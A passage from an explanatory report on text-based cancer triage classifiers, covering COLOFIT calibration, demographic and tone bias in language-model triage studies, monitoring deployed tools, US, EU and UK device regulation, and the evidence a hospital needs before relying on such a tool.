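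The main reason was a change in who took the test. Oxfordshire's GPs at first used FIT for patients with low-risk symptoms. In July 2020, local guidance extended it to patients with high-risk symptoms such as rectal bleeding. As the share of positive results rose towards Nottingham's 22.4%, the predictions became more accurate. The laboratories also used different analysers. Oxford's didn't report values above 400, so a patient with a result of 5,000 and an estimated risk of 46% in Nottingham would have had an estimated risk of 26% in Oxford. When Tamm and colleagues adjusted Oxford's FIT values to resemble Nottingham's, most of the calibration error disappeared.

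Good calibration did not guarantee fewer referrals. COLOFIT's predictions were best calibrated in the first half of 2023, but in that period it needed slightly more referrals than FIT alone to find the same number of cancers.

A hospital also has to choose its threshold before it sees the next patients. The researchers simulated this by applying each period's matching threshold to the next period. In the second half of 2022, referrals would have fallen by 29%, but COLOFIT would have found two fewer cancers than FIT alone, out of 104. It would also have found two fewer in both May to December 2021 and the first half of 2023, and one or two more in the other periods. With about 100 cancers per period, a few patients' scores can shift the matching threshold, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

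According to Primary Care Notebook's *COLOFIT and colorectal cancer*, several UK professional bodies endorsed a consensus statement in October 2026 that replaces the FIT threshold of 10 with a COLOFIT risk of 1%. A service can skip local validation only if its analyser is compatible, at least 17% of its FIT results are 10 or more, and 1.3% to 1.6% of its patients have bowel cancer. None of the six Oxford periods would have qualified. In June, NICE (2026) listed its own assessment of COLOFIT as in progress.

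The 1% threshold is also higher than the matching threshold in five of the six periods, so in Oxford it would probably have missed some cancers that FIT alone would have caught. Tamm and colleagues report that in East Lancashire, COLOFIT at 1% would have led to 1,495 fewer referrals and found 287 cancers instead of 295, or one more missed cancer for every 187 referrals avoided. By the standard of a 3% referral threshold, which accepts about 32 needless referrals for each cancer found, the avoided referrals outweigh the missed cancers.

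### The same symptoms in a different patient

To test whether a model treats patients equally, researchers can change one detail of a case, such as the patient's sex, and compare the answers. They also need to know how often the model's answer changes when the case stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models chose a different clinical action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs.

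*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how a patient's sex affects emergency triage. The study took 9,346 cases based on hospital records, made a second version of each with the patient's sex and first name swapped, and had five models assign an urgency category to both. The two categories differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. When they differed for DeepSeek-V3.1, the woman got the less urgent category about twice as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34 to 1. Nemotron-3-Super gave the man the less urgent category only slightly more often than the woman.

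Removing the patient's name, age and sex from the text cut the share of Gemini's answers that changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what rerunning the same prompt would produce. A cancer classifier can't simply leave out age and sex, because both affect the risk of cancer. When prompted to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the urgency that hospital staff had assigned, and four changed their answers more often.

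Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line to children's emergency cases, giving a detail such as race, language, insurance or housing. They instructed the models to ignore such details, but the urgency ratings changed in 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. That range may be too low, because another table in the paper shows that MedGemma-27B-Text, a medical model, changed more than 70% of its answers when the added line was about race or language.

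Much of the effect came from adding any line at all. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed its answer in 19% of cases when the researchers added that the family spoke English and in 26% when they added that the family needed an interpreter. It mostly rated cases less urgent with the line about English and more urgent with the line about an interpreter. Larger models and medical models did not reliably change their answers less often. Fine-tuning Qwen on triage cases, most of them with urgency levels assigned by nurses, lowered its rate of changed answers from 16% to 5%. The fine-tuned model still responded to real warning signs, raising the urgency of every case when the researchers added a seizure.

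The direction of the bias also varies between studies. Qwen2.5-7B tended to assign lower urgency to children from high-income areas. But in a study by Omar and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, nine models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that another version of Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

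The tone of a text can affect a model's accuracy as much as the patient's identity. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten doctors whether patients could manage at home, needed to be seen or needed a test or referral. The cases included posts from an online forum and summaries of cancer patients. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. When the researchers made the descriptions more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

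Rewriting a case can change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the rewriting. On average across changes of gender and tone, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1's by 14.2. The models were also more likely than doctors to recommend care the patient didn't need. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) likewise reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients speak for themselves, as they will when using the NHS App's triage tool.

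Some newer models show less bias, at least on narrow tasks. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on short pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

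Answers varied much more between models than between patients. One model chose the high opioid dose for a white male patient in 6% of its answers, while another chose it for the same patient in 93%. Turning on a model's reasoning setting also shifted its pain ratings by up to half a point out of ten. A hospital should therefore test the exact model and settings it plans to use. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on cancer referrals, so it is not yet known whether those models have the same problem.

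### When some patients' notes say less

A classifier can give every patient's text the same treatment and still miss more cancers in one group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with cancer who have lost weight. GPs record the weight loss for 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second, perhaps because appointments with an interpreter leave less time for questions. The classifier flags 90% of people whose notes mention weight loss and 40% of the others:

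First group: (80 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.4) = 80 cancers flagged

Second group: (50 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.4) = 65 cancers flagged

A test that changed only the patient's stated language would find nothing wrong, because the classifier never uses it. The hospital would have to compare sensitivity between the groups, or check how often each group's notes mention the main symptoms.

Evaluations often leave out the people with the least information in their records. Vagliano and colleagues excluded patients with no GP notes in the two years they studied, so their 93% sensitivity doesn't cover people who rarely see a doctor. A tool that relies on notes can't help those patients, and they may wait longer if it draws attention to everyone else.

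Even a large study can have too few patients in some groups to compare them. In the Oxford data, 495 of the 659 people with bowel cancer were white and 149 had not stated their ethnicity, leaving at most 15 with any other recorded ethnicity. If COLOFIT had found 13 of those 15, its true sensitivity in that group could have been from about 60% to 98%.

### Monitoring a classifier in use

For each document, a hospital should keep the original, the text the classifier received, the model version and settings, the prompt, the probabilities, the threshold and what staff did next. The settings should include the number of questions in each request, since changing that number alone changed Nimble's accuracy. The hospital also needs a link to later cancer diagnoses, and each patient's age, sex, ethnicity, language and GP practice so that it can compare groups.

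Those diagnoses can take months to appear. Vagliano and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, the median time from a patient's first visit with symptoms of lung cancer to a registered diagnosis is 49 days. Tamm and colleagues followed patients for 180 days after their FIT, and another 168 bowel cancers appeared after that.

Cancers that a classifier misses tend to be diagnosed later than those it flags, because nobody is looking for them. An early audit will therefore usually make the classifier's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the classifier flags 85. Two months later, the hospital has confirmed 70 of the flagged cancers and only 3 of the other 15. An audit at that point would give a sensitivity of 96% (70 ÷ 73), when the true figure is 85%.

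A drop in sensitivity is also harder to detect when there are few cancers. In a period with 100 cancers, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% could score from about 84% to 96% by chance, so a real drop to 85% might go unnoticed.

A hospital can see some signs that its patients are changing immediately, long before it can count the cancers. In Oxford, for example, the number of FITs rose from fewer than 411 a month before July 2020 to more than 1,400 by 2023, and the share of positive results rose from 11.7% in September 2021 to 18.8% in February 2024. For a text classifier, similar signs include the number and length of letters, the share with blank fields, the share that the classifier flags or declines, and how often staff overrule it. None of these measures missed cancers directly, and the share flagged can stay constant while false alarms replace real cases.

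A hospital can catch technical changes within a day by running a fixed set of test letters through the whole system every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Each run starts from the original files, because starting from extracted text would miss the kind of change that affected Kentucky's reports. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the hospital first needs to measure how much.

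Staff should also read a random sample of unflagged letters. According to Primary Care Notebook, the COLOFIT consensus statement suggests a more targeted check, in which services review patients who had a FIT result of 10 or more but a COLOFIT risk below 1%, and who then developed bowel cancer. The old rule would have referred these patients, but the new one did not. A hospital with a text classifier could do the same check if staff kept sorting a sample of letters the old way.

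Different warning signs call for different responses.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test letters get different answers | The model, its settings or the text extraction has changed | Stop using the output until someone has found the cause and retested the system |
| The share flagged or declined leaves its usual range | New patients, forms or templates | Read a sample of recent letters within days |
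| Cancers differ from the predicted number, but ranking is steady | Prevalence or the scale of the scores has changed | Recalibrate and set the threshold again |
| Ranking gets worse | The wording or the patients have changed | Retrain or replace the model |
| Several missed cancers have the same cause | The classifier misreads one kind of text | Stop using it for those letters and reread earlier ones |

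For the third sign, a service that expects 100 cancers should allow for chance, since anything from about 80 to 120 is consistent with correct predictions. The ratio of 1.8 in Oxford's early periods was far outside that range. Recalibration was the right response because the ranking was still good.

A hospital can safely stop using a classifier only if it has enough staff to read the letters instead. It also has to recheck the letters the classifier sorted before anyone noticed the fault, starting with those it marked as routine, because some of those patients may still be waiting to be seen.

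## When is a triage classifier a regulated medical device, and what must its maker prove?

A classifier's legal status depends mainly on its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. Software that codes pathology reports for a cancer registry is normally outside medical device law, but nearly the same software is normally a medical device if its maker sells it to set the order in which a consultant reads referral letters. Countries differ most over alerts to clinicians. American law exempts some software whose reasoning a clinician can check, while the European Union and the United Kingdom have no equivalent exemption.

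The table applies each place's general rules as they stand in December 2026. A regulator could take a different view of a particular product.

| Use | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding reports for a registry | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Sorting urgent referrals for a consultant | Probably a device if it reorders the queue; possibly exempt if it only labels letters that the consultant reads | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, possibly in the lowest class |
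| Alerting a GP to possible cancer | Possibly exempt if the GP can check the reasons; otherwise a device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, possibly in the lowest class |

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### The American exemption

Under US law, medical devices include software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Coding reports for cancer statistics has none of these purposes, so registry software doesn't need an exemption. That would change if a registry began sending its codes back to hospitals to help clinicians find patients who needed treatment, even if the model stayed the same. HHS's low-risk rating of the MOSSAIC system came from an exercise separate from this legal test.

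The other two uses concern the care of individual patients. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, decision support software is not a device if its intended use meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
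4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the current interpretation. Text classifiers usually meet the first two conditions. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, as does a single test result such as a FIT value, but analysing the scan itself would make the software a device.

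FDA treats any image as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. Taken literally, this would cover a scanned referral form of the kind RAPTOR+ reads, although FDA's examples are scans and pictures of the body or its tissues. The second condition also requires accepted sources to support the relevance of the patient information the software uses. Weight loss clearly qualifies. The information used by the Dutch lung cancer model might not, because the model draws on whatever words appear in a GP's notes and its developers can't say which of them raise a patient's score.

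The third condition covers only recommendations to licensed, registered or certified health professionals. A triage tool that advises patients directly is therefore a device in the United States, and one that reception staff use to sort requests probably is too.

### Risk scores and single recommendations

To meet the third condition, software must inform a clinician's judgement without giving a specific diagnosis or instruction. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific diagnosis, which made the software a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position, saying it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

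Two of its examples resemble cancer triage. One is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a clinician to consider, much like a cancer risk score on a GP's screen. The other sorts people with chronic back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, and a clinician reviews the recommendation. A program that suggested "urgent clinic" or "routine appointment" for each referral letter would work similarly.

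Software in this group is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again. National Law Review points out that the guidance also doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In cancer triage, more than one option is often appropriate. For a patient with a 3% risk of bowel cancer, a GP might refer immediately or order a FIT first.

### Urgent decisions

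Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. The cardiovascular score in the FDA's example would be a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The same rule applies to software that takes text as input. For example, the FDA classes software as a device if it uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A sepsis alarm is also a device.

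None of the examples deals with suspected cancer, where "urgent" usually means days or weeks. A GP who sees a cancer alert during a consultation can read the notes before deciding, so the alert is probably not time-critical in the FDA's sense. The Kaiser Permanente classifier is a less clear case, because it picks out messages that a clinician should read within 24 to 48 hours.

### Models that a clinician can't check

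The closest example to a text-based cancer classifier is software that uses a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has time to study the evidence. FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons:

- The doctor can't tell which information the software took from the record or the report.
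- The maker doesn't show that its training and test data were independent, or describe the patients well enough for the doctor to judge whether the results apply to their own.
- The doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Better documentation could deal with the first two, but the third is difficult for a neural network. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer.

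The fourth condition therefore favours easily checked software over more accurate software. A tool like LEO, which applies fixed rules to details from GP notes, could plausibly be exempt in the United States if each alert showed the sentence, rule and guideline it relied on. A tool that showed only "lung cancer risk 3.4%" would probably not be exempt, even if it found more cancers.

Software that sorts a queue of letters is probably a device, because it would be hard to argue that it only supports the consultant's judgement. A consultant who reads every letter can compare the software's label with the text. But if the software reorders the letters, nobody reviews why a letter was placed at the bottom until that patient's turn comes.

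### What an American submission contains

A maker whose software is a device usually needs FDA permission before selling it, through one of three main routes. A 510(k) submission must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. A text-based cancer classifier with no close predecessor would probably need the De Novo route.

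The agency set out what it wants to see from AI products in a January 2025 draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. For a cancer classifier, this would include:

- who would use it, on which patients and with what documents
- where the training and test data came from, and how the maker kept them separate
- how the maker established which patients had cancer
- its performance overall and in important groups of patients, with the uncertainty in each figure
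- evidence that users understand the output
- plans for cybersecurity and for monitoring performance after release.

The draft also includes an example model card, which briefly summarises how a model works and how well it performed. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), finalising this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

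### Agreeing updates in advance

A significant change to a device normally requires another submission. A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the original submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact.

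Suppose the maker of a referral classifier wants to recalibrate it at each hospital twice a year. An invented plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker proposes |
|---|---|
| Changes | Recalibrate the probabilities on local letters, but keep the same users, inputs and list of cancers |
| Method | Take 2,000 recent letters with known outcomes, fit the correction on half and test it on the other half; release the update only if sensitivity at the 3% threshold has not fallen |
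| Impact | The correction could suit common cancers and make rare ones harder to find, so test every update on a separate set with extra rare cancers |

A reviewer should question the second row. If 7% of letters concern patients with cancer, the test set of 1,000 includes only about 70 such letters. With a true sensitivity of 90%, chance alone could move the measured figure by about seven percentage points in either direction, so a harmful update could easily pass the plan's test.

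It also can't cover changes the maker doesn't know about, such as a supplier replacing a hosted language model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, whoever built the model inside it. The agency asked how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite in their own submissions.

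One question in the paper is whether greater uncertainty before release could be acceptable if makers monitored their products closely afterwards. Accepting it would be risky for cancer triage, because monitoring is slow to reveal missed cancers.

The discussion paper is not policy and doesn't address which generative tools count as devices. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

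### Has any text-based cancer triage tool been authorised?

An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. If that is right, the FDA has authorised no generative tool for cancer triage, and there is no official review of evidence for one. The statement doesn't cover encoders or other classifiers that don't generate text. The FDA's public list groups AI devices by medical specialty, not by whether they read text, so the total doesn't show whether any of them triages cancer from clinical documents.

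UpDoc's account conflicts with the spokesperson's. In June 2026, the company announced clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced the clearance to 23 December 2025 and found that the device manages insulin in adults. The accounts may differ because the language model handles the conversation while the FDA's clearance concerns the insulin dosing. Either way, the clearance provides no evidence about finding cancer.

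A few generative tools have breakthrough designation, which gives a maker faster access to FDA reviewers but not permission to sell the product. MedTech Dive lists one from Modella AI that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. Because it analyses images, it could not qualify for the decision support exemption.

In Europe and Britain, a product can be sold legally even if no government agency has judged its accuracy. An independent organisation checks the maker's evidence for higher-risk devices, but for the lowest class the maker itself declares that the product complies. A hospital therefore needs to ask what class a tool is in, who checked it and for what intended use. A certificate for extracting symptoms from letters doesn't show that the same tool is safe for deciding which patients wait.

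### The European Union's rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or prediction. Official guidance excludes software intended only for epidemiological studies or registers, because it doesn't act for the benefit of individual patients. Registry coding therefore falls outside the regulation.

The other two uses are normally inside it, even if a clinician can check every step. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software can be a device if it detects drug interactions and excessive doses by comparing a patient's data with the drugs a doctor wants to prescribe. The FDA lists drug interaction alerts as an example of software that can be exempt. A cancer alert could likewise be exempt in the US but need a certificate in the EU.

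Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in risk class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm.

| What the decisions could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Neither of these | IIa |

Read literally, Rule 11 could put a cancer classifier in class III, because a missed tumour can kill. Under the official guidance, classification also depends on how much the output influences care, which can lower the class. Triage counts as guiding the next step rather than making the diagnosis, which points to class IIa for a serious condition and IIb for a critical one. Whether cancer is serious or critical in this sense is debatable, and the answer may differ between a skin lesion and suspected acute leukaemia.

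In any of these classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The maker must show three things about the software's clinical performance: that its output has an accepted link to the disease, that it processes its input correctly (for example, by distinguishing "no weight loss" from "weight loss"), and that its output is useful for the intended patients. A test on invented forms could support the second but not the third.

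### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act adds further duties. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Rule 11 therefore makes nearly all cancer triage classifiers high-risk. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, use relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation, design the system to record events automatically and state its accuracy in the instructions. It must also design the product so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Hospitals' duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

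These duties don't yet apply. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. The new date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place.

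The Act separately lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, and the duties for systems on that list start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Sorting suspected cancer referrals over days or weeks is probably not emergency healthcare, but the listing might cover a general tool that sorts everyone who contacts a hospital, including people with chest pain.

Under the Act's grace period, a system already on the market when the duties start generally doesn't have to meet them until its maker changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid major changes, even if a newer model would miss fewer cancers.

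The amendment is also meant to reduce duplication. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements where other legislation, such as device law, gives equivalent protection. Until the European Commission uses this mechanism, a maker has to plan for both sets of rules.

### The United Kingdom's rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. According to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and intended purpose is a core principle of those rules. Software that applies an algorithm to a patient's details to guide a clinician is usually a device, but an electronic copy of a referral guideline usually isn't, because the clinician does the reasoning.

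The 2002 regulations are based on an older European directive that does not contain Rule 11. Decision support software can therefore fall into class I, the lowest class, in which makers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents. Those duties help only if someone recognises that the software contributed to a late diagnosis.

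In England, two NHS clinical safety standards apply whether or not the classifier is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker of health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses it. Each organisation must have a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable training. It must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

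The maker of a referral classifier might list "patient with cancer placed in routine queue" in its log. Possible causes include a misread negation, a blank form and a failed scan. The maker might respond by sending unreadable forms to a person. The hospital would then have to show that someone is available to read them, even during holidays. Registry coding would normally be outside these standards because it doesn't affect patients' immediate care.

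Neither standard sets a minimum sensitivity. A maker could follow DCB0129 correctly and still conclude that missing one cancer in five was acceptable. The hospital has to read the safety case and decide whether it agrees.

NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health technologies is for judging whether a product is worth buying. It sorts products into three tiers by function, and tools that guide diagnosis are in the highest. Makers should show that the product is effective and that its benefits appear in real use, have a plan for tracking changes in performance, and estimate the product's costs. The framework is voluntary, so a tool can be legal to sell without meeting it.

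The device rules may change. The MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on a new framework, and its call for evidence received 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient. People who respond to such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure may not reflect wider opinion. The commission announced its recommendations on 10 September in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), but they don't themselves change the law.

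Britain is also behind the United States in regulating planned updates. The MHRA tested AI products with their developers, and its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) then recommended clear guidance on change control plans and an update to the agency's advice on which software counts as a device.

### Does lighter regulation leave a gap?

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's 2026 guidance changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The change is substantial for cancer triage, because a risk score that counted as an ordinary device under the 2022 guidance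 may now escape enforcement if it meets the other conditions.

The case for the lighter approach is reasonable because some alerts only apply published referral criteria that a GP could look up. Reviewing each of these alerts as a device would cost money and delay its use, and patients would still depend on a busy GP remembering the criteria. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but its concern about delay is still valid.

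Uncertainty about the rules also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that until the FDA clarifies its requirements, many companies are focusing on administrative tools and other functions that don't trigger device rules. Some could therefore be avoiding the cancer tools that most need careful testing.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same publication that standards for monitoring tools already in use are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". Large academic hospitals may have staff who can check whether a tool still works well, but small practices probably don't.

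The exemption also relies heavily on clinicians noticing mistakes, yet even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan were less accurate when some of the advice they received was wrong. FDA recognises that people can follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, though its conditions deal mainly with the first problem. A GP can check the reasons for an alert but has no recommendation to check when no alert appears.

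For that reason, the exemption is easier to justify for a label on a letter that a consultant will read anyway than for software that determines which letters or patients get attention. A GP alert falls between the two. A missed alert does little harm if GPs keep looking for cancer as carefully as before, but if they start to find the absence of an alert reassuring, the software influences every consultation, including those without an alert.

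In the United States, the health secretary can bring an exempt software function back under device law, after giving notice and taking comments, if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But makers of exempt software don't have the same duty as device makers to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, so the government might never receive the evidence it needs to do this.

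## What evidence should a hospital have before it relies on one?

Before relying on a text-based cancer classifier, a hospital should have results from its own documents, a trial run on live cases with enough cancers to estimate how many it misses, and a comparison showing that patients get a diagnosis sooner with the classifier. Most published evidence comes only from tests on stored records. The best randomised trial of a text-reading tool for following up scan results had 275 patients and measured whether they completed their follow-up, not whether doctors found cancers earlier.

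### From stored records to a trial

Each step in this sequence answers a question that the one before it leaves open.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on stored records | How often the classifier is right on past cases | Whether it works on this hospital's letters |
| Local validation on the hospital's own past documents | Whether accuracy and calibration hold up with local patients and templates | Whether the live system will receive the same text, on time |
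| Silent trial on live cases | How many cases it flags, declines or fails to process, and which cancers it misses | How staff will respond to its answers |
| Supervised use, with staff still reading every case | Whether staff follow wrong answers, and how long checking takes | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised or stepped comparison | Whether patients get a diagnosis sooner or at an earlier stage | Whether the benefit will last once the model or the patients change |

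In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar sequence for heart drugs and recommends locking the model first, so that the hospital later uses the same version it tested.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines. If a supplier says it ran a silent trial, the hospital should ask how many cancers the trial included, how the researchers looked for missed cancers, and what result would have stopped the launch.

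For the last step, randomising individual patients could hide part of the tool's effect, because a GP who sees cancer alerts for some patients may start thinking of cancer more often in the others. Researchers can randomise whole practices instead. In a stepped-wedge trial, every practice eventually gets the tool, in random order. *CASNET2* (Fleming, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial of this kind for software that helps English GPs keep track of patients until their symptoms have gone or have an explanation. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, because more practices have the tool in the later months, when care may also have improved for other reasons.

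The outcome a study measures matters as much as its design. The NHS trial of chest X-ray software would have looked like a success if it had measured reporting time but not time to diagnosis.

### Cancers that nobody counts

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive by urgent referral and 100 have cancer. A classifier flags 80 of the 100. The hospital tests every flagged patient but only a quarter of the others, and finds 5 of the 20 cancers the classifier missed. It then has 85 cancers on record, 80 of them flagged, so it calculates a sensitivity of 94% when the true figure is 80%.

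Patients whom the classifier ranks low have fewer tests, so their cancers are less likely to be found. This is called verification bias. A later audit would find more of the missed cancers, but by then some patients will have moved away or gone to another hospital, so the hospital should check every patient, flagged or not, against a cancer registry. It also has to choose a follow-up period in advance. Too short a period will miss slow-growing cancers that haven't appeared yet, and too long a period will include cancers that no test could have found at referral.

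Testing a random sample of unflagged patients also works. If the quarter in the example was chosen at random, 5 cancers in it would suggest about 20 among all the unflagged patients, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. But this estimate rests on only 5 cancers, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 63% to 92%. The method fails if doctors choose whom to test, because they will pick the patients who worry them most.

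A silent trial largely avoids the bias, since output that nobody sees can't affect who gets tested. It is therefore the hospital's best opportunity to measure sensitivity, and that opportunity ends once staff start acting on the output.

*Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer programme in Israel that used software to search CT reports for wording that suggested a suspicious nodule (a small, rounded spot on the lung) and recommended further tests. A cancer specialist then reviewed the scans. The researchers compared 100 lung cancer patients from the programme with 100 whom community doctors had referred in the usual way. In the programme group, 48% had stage I disease, compared with 27% in the other group.

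The study included only people with confirmed lung cancer who had treatment at the same medical group, so it can't show how many cancers the search missed. It also doesn't show that the programme prevented any late-stage cancers. The comparison group had 27 stage I cancers and 73 later ones. If the software had found 40 more stage I cancers and changed nothing else, 67 of 140 would have been stage I, which is also 48%, but there would still have been 73 later ones. A hospital should track the number of late-stage cancers in its population as well as the share found early.

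The groups were probably also diagnosed in different years, because the programme began in January 2022 and the study covered diagnoses from 2019 to 2022. Time from scan to treatment averaged 2.1 months in the programme and 2.6 months outside it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How many cancers does a test need?

A test with no missed cancers doesn't prove that the classifier never misses any. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n cancers is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

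(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large

A classifier that misses none of 300 cancers could still have a miss rate as high as 1%. Showing that its sensitivity is above 99% therefore requires testing it on about 300 cancers, and on far more patients.

| Setting | Share with cancer | Patients needed for 300 cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent clinic where one patient in ten has cancer | 10% | 3,000 |
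| Urgent clinic with the Leeds figure | 7% | 4,300 |
| Dutch general practice (lung cancer) | 0.45% | 66,000 |

These numbers assume the classifier misses no cancers. With one miss, the test would need about 475 cancers to support the same claim, and with two, about 630. Even an excellent classifier, with a true sensitivity of 99.5%, would miss at least one of 300 cancers 78% of the time, so a hospital that planned for exactly 300 would probably fail to support the claim.

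The total also doesn't show how well the classifier detects rare cancers. If only five of the 300 were pancreatic and the classifier found all five, its miss rate for pancreatic cancer could still be as high as 45%.

Some services don't need 99% sensitivity. If staff reading letters unaided miss 10% of cancers, a classifier that misses 5% could be an improvement. But the hospital has to measure how many cancers its staff miss, using the same patients and follow-up as for the classifier.

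When a test does include misses, the result needs an interval. In the mouth cancer reports, Mallick and Roy found that GLM-5.3-flash, their most accurate model, detected 31 of the 33 tumours at the cut edge, or 94%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

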